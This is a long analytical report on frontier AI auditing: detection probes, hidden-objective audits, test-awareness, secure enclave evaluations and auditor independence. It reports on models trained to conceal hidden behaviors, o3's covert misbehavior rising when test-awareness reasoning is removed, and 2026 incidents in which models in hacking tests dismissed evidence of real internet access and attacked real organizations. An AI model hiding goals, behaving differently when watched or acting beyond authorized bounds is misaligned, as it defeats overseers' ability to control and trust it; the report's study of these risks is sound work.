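**Fairness.** The researchers trained each classifier on its own synthetic dataset and widened or narrowed the gap between the groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from enough outputs alone.

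The other two tasks use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 ranks one pair in ten the wrong way round, and one with 0.98 does so for one pair in fifty.

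A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 95% of lies and flags 5% of honest replies will flag nine or ten lies and about 500 honest replies, and someone has to sort through them all.

In the manipulation case, a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a similar input, chosen because it gets the opposite result. With the answer alone, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

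The lie-detection test used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset, in which models were told either to be truthful or to deceive and then judged whether statements were true. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Averaged over the models, its AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. So 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer.

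Nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

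The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that pretended not to know an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, models that picked a different answer than usual in that situation, and models that misdescribed themselves. With maximum data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the models that picked a different answer, it fell to about chance. More training data made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes did too. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognize traces of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

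The experiments are weak evidence about how to audit a system like Claude or GPT, because the small classifiers take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers. Each score is also a lower bound on what an auditor could do, because a better probe might get more from the same resources. The paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look a little better than they are, as picking the best of 27 leaderboard scores does. In the lie experiment, "data" means transcripts already labeled as honest or deceptive, and an auditor of a new frontier model wouldn't have 3,000 of those. The researchers didn't test access to weights, training data or company records, and they needed full access and the right answers to draw the curves. The method is probably most useful for planning audits, using open models as stand-ins for the closed one.

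### Finding behavior that nobody has described

In those three tasks the auditor knows what to look for. In a harder test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams who didn't know the objective try to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers during training, and three of the teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team limited to queries through an API (the interface through which programs use a model) did not.

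This result does not prove that auditors need weights, though it is often cited as proof. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, while the API-only team had neither. A team with the data alone might have done just as well.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russian interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

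With ordinary chat, the agent found the behavior 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used another AI model to write many varied prompts. They had the target model continue raw text (58.0%), write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or continue a reply the tool had started (51.6%). White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models with the strongest training against confession, they did worse on average than chat alone.

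This result is good evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't help an investigator who can't use it well. The agent often misread the tools' output or followed false leads, and a more capable agent or a human expert might have done better. The hidden behaviors also came from narrow extra training on one base model, and behaviors that arise on their own may be harder to find.

An ordinary chat window usually doesn't let the user begin the model's reply or have the model write the user's messages. An auditor who wants to use the three best tools therefore has to ask for control over the exact text the model receives.

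### Models that recognize tests

Many of the behaviors in AuditBench, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers. But if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more queries of the same kind only produce more good behavior. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, bases its case on this problem. Apollo tests models for their developers before release, so like AVERI it has a stake in deeper access.

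In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote in its reasoning 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test. Tools that read its internal activity found signs of such recognition 6.5% of the time, so an auditor with only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo also reports that when researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment is stronger evidence than the Mythos figures because it shows that the model's belief about being tested changes what it does.

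Apollo Research makes three recommendations:

- Evaluators should get at least the raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and the model's internal activity.
- If a company's own testers can suppress the model's recognition of tests, outside testers should have an equivalent tool.
- More generally, outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the company's own, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

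The recommendation of equal access is the easiest to defend. A company that used a method in its own safety tests has already judged it useful. The main remaining objection is that outsiders might leak something, and that risk depends on how the company gives them access.

The case for giving every evaluator access to a model's internal activity is weaker. The o3 experiment needed the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is less than full white-box access. Tools that read internal activity can also be wrong. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors looked almost perfect until they were tested on new kinds of lies, and a detector for whether a model thinks it is being tested could fail in the same way. Apollo's argument is strongest for questions about deception or deliberate underperformance on tests. It has little bearing on whether a model's average predictions differ between two groups.

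### A request for the weapons claim

To check the 99% figure, a reasonable request might look like this:

- The original requests, the scoring rules and the logs of every run, including abandoned ones.
- A list of the versions in use, inside and outside the company, and a statement of which one the 99% describes.
- The released version with its filters, the same version without them, and a helpful-only version, for at least 20 business days.
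- At least 1,000 queries a day. If the true figure is 99%, one day's requests measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points. The full 20,000 answers, if none contains usable instructions, put the upper limit for that worse failure at about 1 in 6,700.
- The model's full written reasoning, and control over the exact text it receives.
- Interviews with the person who ran the tests and the person who approved the release.
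- Access to internal activity if the reasoning often mentions testing, or if the company's own team used it for the same claim.

The examiner should note next to each item it requests which conclusion depends on it, because the developer will probably deny some requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Without the logs, the examiner could still publish a refusal rate it measured itself, but it shouldn't confirm the developer's 99%.

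## Giving deep access securely

Granting the request for the weapons claim would put both sides' secrets at risk. The developer would have to expose its logs and a version of the model that refuses nothing, and the examiner would have to send its questions to a company that could learn from them. Structured access allows deep tests through a controlled interface or site, without the developer handing over the model. It comes in several forms, and each protects some of these secrets better than others.

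### What can go wrong

A developer can lose control of a model's weights by sharing them, even if only with approved researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Someone without the weights can still copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of queries and training another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models.

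An examiner could carry trade secrets to a rival. A helpful-only model is useful to criminals, and a stolen password would be enough to give them access to it. The examiner's secret test questions could end up in the model's training data. A model trying to break into a simulated network may break into a real one.

RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, published a framework for these risks in May 2026, with support from Google. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access helps each kind of attack. Some of their ratings are:

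| Access to | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
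| Developer's test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgments, and the researchers call them indicative. Few of their examples come from actual outside evaluations. The "high" rating for queries also needs careful interpretation, because evaluators are often hired to get past the safeguards.

Many of the suggested controls are ordinary security practice, such as hardware keys, session logs and passwords that expire automatically. RUSI condenses the paper into four recommendations: don't let security worries block safety-critical tests, agree on names for access levels, adopt shared standards for secure access, and update the framework as incidents come to light. These recommendations are sensible but general. The controls are sorted by type of risk, so a developer that has agreed to AL3 access can't look up which controls would be enough.

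### Interfaces, supervised rooms and cleared staff

With a **restricted interface**, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the examiner sends requests much as a customer would. The developer can switch off the filters for that account, return word probabilities, or fine-tune the model on the examiner's data and keep the resulting weights. It can also log every request and close the account on a set date. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, report that outside evaluations commonly work this way.

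Giving examiners access through an interface protects the weights and costs little, because the developer already runs one for customers. But examiners can only run tests that the interface supports, which usually excludes white-box methods. Sharing word probabilities also carries some risk, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal structure. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could manage this risk. Some researchers have proposed letting examiners submit their own code to run next to the model. That would allow deeper tests, but the developer would read and approve the code first, so it would know what the examiner was looking for.

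An examiner can work on the developer's premises, using company computers that block the copying of files to the outside. The examiner can then use the same tools as the staff, read logs and interview people without the weights leaving the company. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), outsiders who get direct access to frontier weights tend to work much as employees do.

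On-site examination requires travel, supervision and staff time, and a small nonprofit can't place people in five companies at once. Long automated tests that depend on the examiner's own software or computers become difficult to run. Examiners also can't keep their tests secret if the company can see everything on the machine.

**Staged disclosure to a few cleared people.** A developer can release material in stages, giving fewer people access to the more dangerous material. All ten members of a team might query the released model, while two whom the developer has screened use the helpful-only version and one reads the analysis of how criminals could misuse it. Hurel and colleagues recommend such tiers and a requirement to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

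Screening takes time and may exclude foreign researchers or academics who can't get clearance. It rules out testing by a large, varied crowd, and colleagues without clearance can't check the results. It also doesn't stop someone who already has legitimate access, like the Anthropic contractor in the group that used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization.

### Why the evaluator needs privacy too

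In all three arrangements, the developer can usually watch the examiner work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this undermines the examination, and that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer.

They define the problem with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap or if P_E and R_M do, and the problem is mutual if both pairs overlap.

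In the weapons case, the filters' thresholds are in the first overlap, because the company wants to hide them and the examiner needs them. The second overlap is less obvious, because the company has no direct need for the examiner's 1,000 requests. But it wants to be sure that someone using a model without safeguards stays within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to do that is to read everything the person sends.

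A developer that sees an auditor's test questions could train on them, even by accident, and the next test would make the model look safer than it is. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous or classified.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat on it. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognized the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when outside tests are happening and controls the system throughout.

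Some developers promise customers not to store their data, but an evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise. The organizers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

There are two main objections to this argument. The first is that secret tests are hard to scrutinize, so a bad evaluator could go unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that secrecy could depend on how sensitive the subject is. The second is that developers know their models best and could help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have made the audit more successful if they had known more about the group's approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can give the evaluator more access and information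 without seeing the tests. They accept that the evaluator may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, because they think independence is worth it.

Evaluators have the strongest reason to keep their questions secret when they want to reuse a fixed set on many models for years. An expert who improvises attacks for one audit has less reason for secrecy, because those attacks won't be used again.

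One solution is for a neutral third party to see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same person or organization.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would see only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

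An enclave doesn't protect data if the software inside it copies the data out. So as each layer of software loads, the system computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, a step called attestation. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, an outsider can compute the expected fingerprints, compare them, and send data only if they match. The outsider must still trust the chip's manufacturer and assume it isn't conspiring with the cloud company.

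Two parties who don't trust each other can use an enclave for a joint calculation. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in their balance. The program outputs who is richer and then deletes everything.

An AI evaluation is harder because the programs are secret as well. A developer doesn't want to reveal the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

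### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google had used this method on one of its own models. "Double-blind" here means that Google couldn't see the test questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The partners were AVERI, the industry consortium MLCommons, the nonprofit OpenMined, which makes the software, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

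1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the questions and scoring code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If the two sets of code must fit together, each side can upload a dummy version for the other to practice on.
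5. Both sides upload their real code and secret material, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should get it.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI held the keys to the questions and answers, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran its own private questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

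Isaac and colleagues wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Several caveats in the technical report weaken this claim. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace in time, so the evaluators could neither inspect all of the code nor confine it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because the build requires private keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation.

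The pilot still shows that two organizations can complete such a test with a commercial model. But an evaluator who thought Google might cheat would have had to take a good deal on trust, and the seven steps don't verify that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. The team published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini did well.

The computing overhead is probably small. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, though that figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. They say the main bottleneck is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Reviewing code in advance also makes the method better suited to fixed question sets than to experts who change their approach after each answer. The largest models don't fit on one chip and would need a cluster of enclaves, which is the team's next goal.

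### Tests on encrypted data

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust a chipmaker. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the owner of the key can read. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Both methods are far slower than ordinary computing.

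They also tend to protect only one side. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), which concerns a model that analyzes genetic data, the data owner sees the model's intermediate results at every nonlinear step (any step beyond multiplying and adding). The researchers say a determined user could extract the weights from these results. An AI audit run this way would protect the auditor's questions but not the developer's weights. Bucknall and colleagues found the opposite gap in two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs, because both assume that the developer sees the whole audit. These methods are probably not yet practical for deep tests of frontier models.

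### When models reached real systems

The arrangements so far protect against risks from people. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues named model misbehavior as a source of risk but left it largely outside their framework, and that summer it became the main problem.

The Claude incidents described earlier took place in test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had made the same mistake. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, counted four incidents, and found no others as serious.

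Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why nobody noticed the incidents sooner. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Hacking test logs are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking test so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the test in July, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in general, because all the runs came from one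 exercise and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. But nobody was watching the runs live, so the alert came afterward, from general security monitoring. The models had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and an error in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved.

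In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. If that is right, correct instructions won't be enough. AISI similarly concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

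### The new safeguards and their price

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. It asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before starting, the evaluator looks for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision and confirms that each task has a solution.
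- The instructions list what is off limits, and they give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

AISI made similar changes. It now has to justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, because someone may register a matching website at any time. OpenAI promised to review how it sets up outside tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also began to require monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every test where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

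These rules make some tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could help them do. The checks also take time, and a thorough search for weaknesses is hard to fit into a 48-hour job. Anthropic now also has a say in whether evaluators of its unreleased models may use the internet. That is reasonable after what happened, but a company could use the same power to block a test it expects to go badly.

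Under Anthropic's rules the evaluator runs the monitor, so live monitoring doesn't have to expose the evaluator's questions. But Anthropic found the incidents in Irregular's environment by reading its own transcripts, and Irregular learned of them from Anthropic. In a double-blind test, the developer would have had no transcripts to read. Anyone who agrees to a secret test of a model's hacking skills should decide beforehand who will read the logs, how soon, and who can stop the run.

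## Choosing and paying auditors without making them dependent

An auditor with deep access may still soften its conclusions if it needs something from the company it examines, such as money. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs models to test and computers to run them on. The developer often supplies both, and it decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

### What an auditor can come to need

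Under the auditee-pays model, the examined company hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors compete for these contracts, which gives them a reason to be easy on the client. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can end in "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Like the AEF-1 standard, they call for fees that don't depend on the findings. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

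Other professions treat income from one client as a threat to independence once it passes a set share of an auditor's annual fees, typically 10% or 15%. Frontier AI may have too few companies for such a limit. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

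Free computing power creates a milder dependence. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it gets some free computing from them and works with their unreleased models. According to NPR, METR disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator could pay the normal price to test a released model, but an unreleased model has no price, and usually only its developer can run it.

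The need for future access is probably harder to escape than the need for fees or credits. An evaluator that only tests unreleased models has no work if developers stop inviting it. Auditors in other industries face similar pressure, but Brundage and colleagues point out that mandatory audits, standard contracts and regulators partly protect them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

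People also move between developers and evaluators. Someone who leaves a developer may still own its shares, and an evaluator's employee may hope to work for a developer next. A strict ban on such moves would exclude many of the few people who know how to do this work.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's experience helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which Anthropic wants its evaluators to draw on. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

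That experience also creates a conflict of interest, because Accenture earns money by helping clients use Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

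Suppose Faculty finds that Claude's safeguards are much weaker than Anthropic claims. If Accenture publishes the finding, its own clients may hesitate to buy the Claude projects it has trained thousands of people to deliver. Capping an auditor's fees as a share of its revenue wouldn't prevent this conflict of interest. Even if Anthropic spent its whole billion on Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, a tiny share of Accenture's tens of billions in revenue.

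Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, and is discussing pilots that METR and others would fund with their own money. The deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

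None of this deals with the joint business. When NPR asked both companies about it, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't mention the conflict. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 researchers published an open letter on the day of the announcement asking for, among other things, evaluators with no other significant business with the developers they examine.

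Accenture has reasons to be honest, since its clients depend on Claude and would blame Accenture if it had hidden a serious flaw. But Enron's auditors also had a reputation to protect. Financial regulators therefore restrict what else an auditor may sell to a client, and Brundage and colleagues want similar restrictions in AI.

Choosing a different large firm might not help much. Anthropic has made Claude available to more than 470,000 people at Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting firms, and the two companies are building products together.

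One possible compromise is to give Accenture a narrower job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked for a developer could do a specific technical task as subcontractors, while someone without such ties leads the audit. Accenture could run tests and leave the conclusions to a lead auditor with no such ties. The lead might then be in charge in name only, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

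Brundage and colleagues also draw a lesson from the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the plane's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Accenture's evaluators are in a better position because Anthropic doesn't employ them, but they will work among Anthropic's staff, and Accenture will want to keep Anthropic as a client.

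### OpenAI's reported bid for Goodfire

Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside AI models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors, alongside METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce. The same day, a news report revealed that OpenAI had recently tried to buy Goodfire.

OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer, while investigating its own safety incidents, according to a story in The Information that IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, took part in the discussions. A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's last funding round, in February, had valued it at $1.25 billion. The two sides didn't agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers thought staying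 independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run.

An offer of this size could influence an evaluator even after the evaluator declines it. A founder who owned a tenth of the shares would have received about $500 million, and might hope for another offer later. Goodfire's refusal isn't strong evidence of independence, since its reported reason was commercial. But an evaluator with several developers as customers has less to lose by upsetting one of them.

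Anthropic also has a stake in Goodfire. It joined a $50 million funding round reported in Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), and IT之家 puts its share at $1 million, or 2% of the round. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called research of this kind one of "the best bets" for understanding AI models. The stake is small, but it would give OpenAI an excuse to dismiss a bad result as the work of a rival's partner.

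How much these ties matter depends on Goodfire's job. OpenAI's announcement describes all four organizations as evaluating it independently. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, compares the arrangement to contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find problems during training, and a conflict of interest does limited harm there because OpenAI can check the results itself. The same ties would disqualify Goodfire from telling the public whether OpenAI's models were safe.

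OpenAI had already bought another company that tests AI systems. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) reported that developers used Promptfoo's tools to compare models from several companies, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI promised to keep supporting the open-source versions. Promptfoo was valued at about $85.5 million in 2025, a small sum for OpenAI, which could consider paying $5 billion for Goodfire.

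An audit contract could reduce this risk by requiring both sides to disclose past offers and banning talks about a sale during the audit and for at least a year afterward.

### Who else could pay

Most evaluators are now funded by a mix of donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Even if someone else pays, the company may still be free to choose the auditor, so the table covers both who pays and who chooses.

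| Source of money | Who would choose the auditor | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The examined company | The company | Auditors compete to please it |
| The auditor's own funds, with no fee | The company, by deciding whom to let in | The auditor still needs access and often free computing |
| Philanthropy | Donors decide whom to fund, and the company whom to let in | Donors have their own ties, or stop giving |
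| A levy on the industry | Whoever runs the fund | The companies control the fund, or some refuse to join |
| Insurers | The insurer, as a condition of coverage | The insurer ignores harms it doesn't cover |
| Government | An agency or regulator | Low salaries, political pressure, budget cuts |

METR refuses fees and relies on donations. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It didn't charge OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face break-in, and it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its six-week project at OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

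Refusing fees removes the risk that an auditor shades its findings to win a bigger contract. But the auditor still needs funding, and critics can question where it comes from. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement, as The Straits Times reports it, covers companies and executives, so it doesn't answer a complaint about investors or ordinary employees. A list of large donors and their holdings in AI companies would answer that complaint.

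An **industry levy** could raise a lot of money cheaply. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $120 million, almost nine times the contributions METR received in 2024. But if the companies' own association ran the fund, they would still be choosing their auditors, only together instead of separately. An independent administrator could assign auditors and let a company object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Even then, developers that stayed out would neither pay nor be audited.

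Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a financial reason to want accurate answers. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers of auditors. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their coverage, and the rest are more likely to cover the use of AI products than the development of new models. An insurer that pays at most $500 million also has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so the auditors it hires might neglect the worst outcomes.

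Governments have no client to please, but they struggle to match private salaries. Large customers in fields such as health care could also pay for audits, though each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from a new source of funding. An independently run levy looks like the best option for regular audits, because it is the only one in the table that could take control of both the fee and the choice of auditor away from the company without relying on donors, insurers or the state.

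Keeping several sources of funding would still be sensible. Brundage and colleagues point out that farmers, processing plants and government inspectors all test milk, with different methods and incentives, so one group may catch what another misses. Similarly, an evaluator funded by donors could catch something that one funded by a levy had reason to overlook.

### Money is growing faster than staff

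METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months (CNBC, 2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may pay out commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than before. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round.

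Outside evaluators still have few staff. CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 people, and that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together had a few hundred working on frontier AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

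Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, about a third of the staff Apollo had in January. Similar teams at all six companies in the accord would take 36 people, roughly twice that staff. Money is less of a constraint than staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so $71 million would pay for up to 70 audits, far more than METR could carry out with its current staff.

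The shortage of qualified auditors makes independence harder to protect. If only a few organizations can do audits, a developer can't easily replace one that has a conflict of interest, and an evaluator may have to hire from the companies it examines. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and other academics, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income.

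Demand eventually produced enough product-testing laboratories outside AI, but a handful of large organizations came to dominate the industry, partly because they can spread the cost of equipment and accreditation over many kinds of products. If AI auditing develops the same way, large firms will do much of it, and Accenture and Deloitte already have other business with developers. Small specialists are less likely to have a consulting business to protect, but they have fewer other clients if a developer drops them.

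### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

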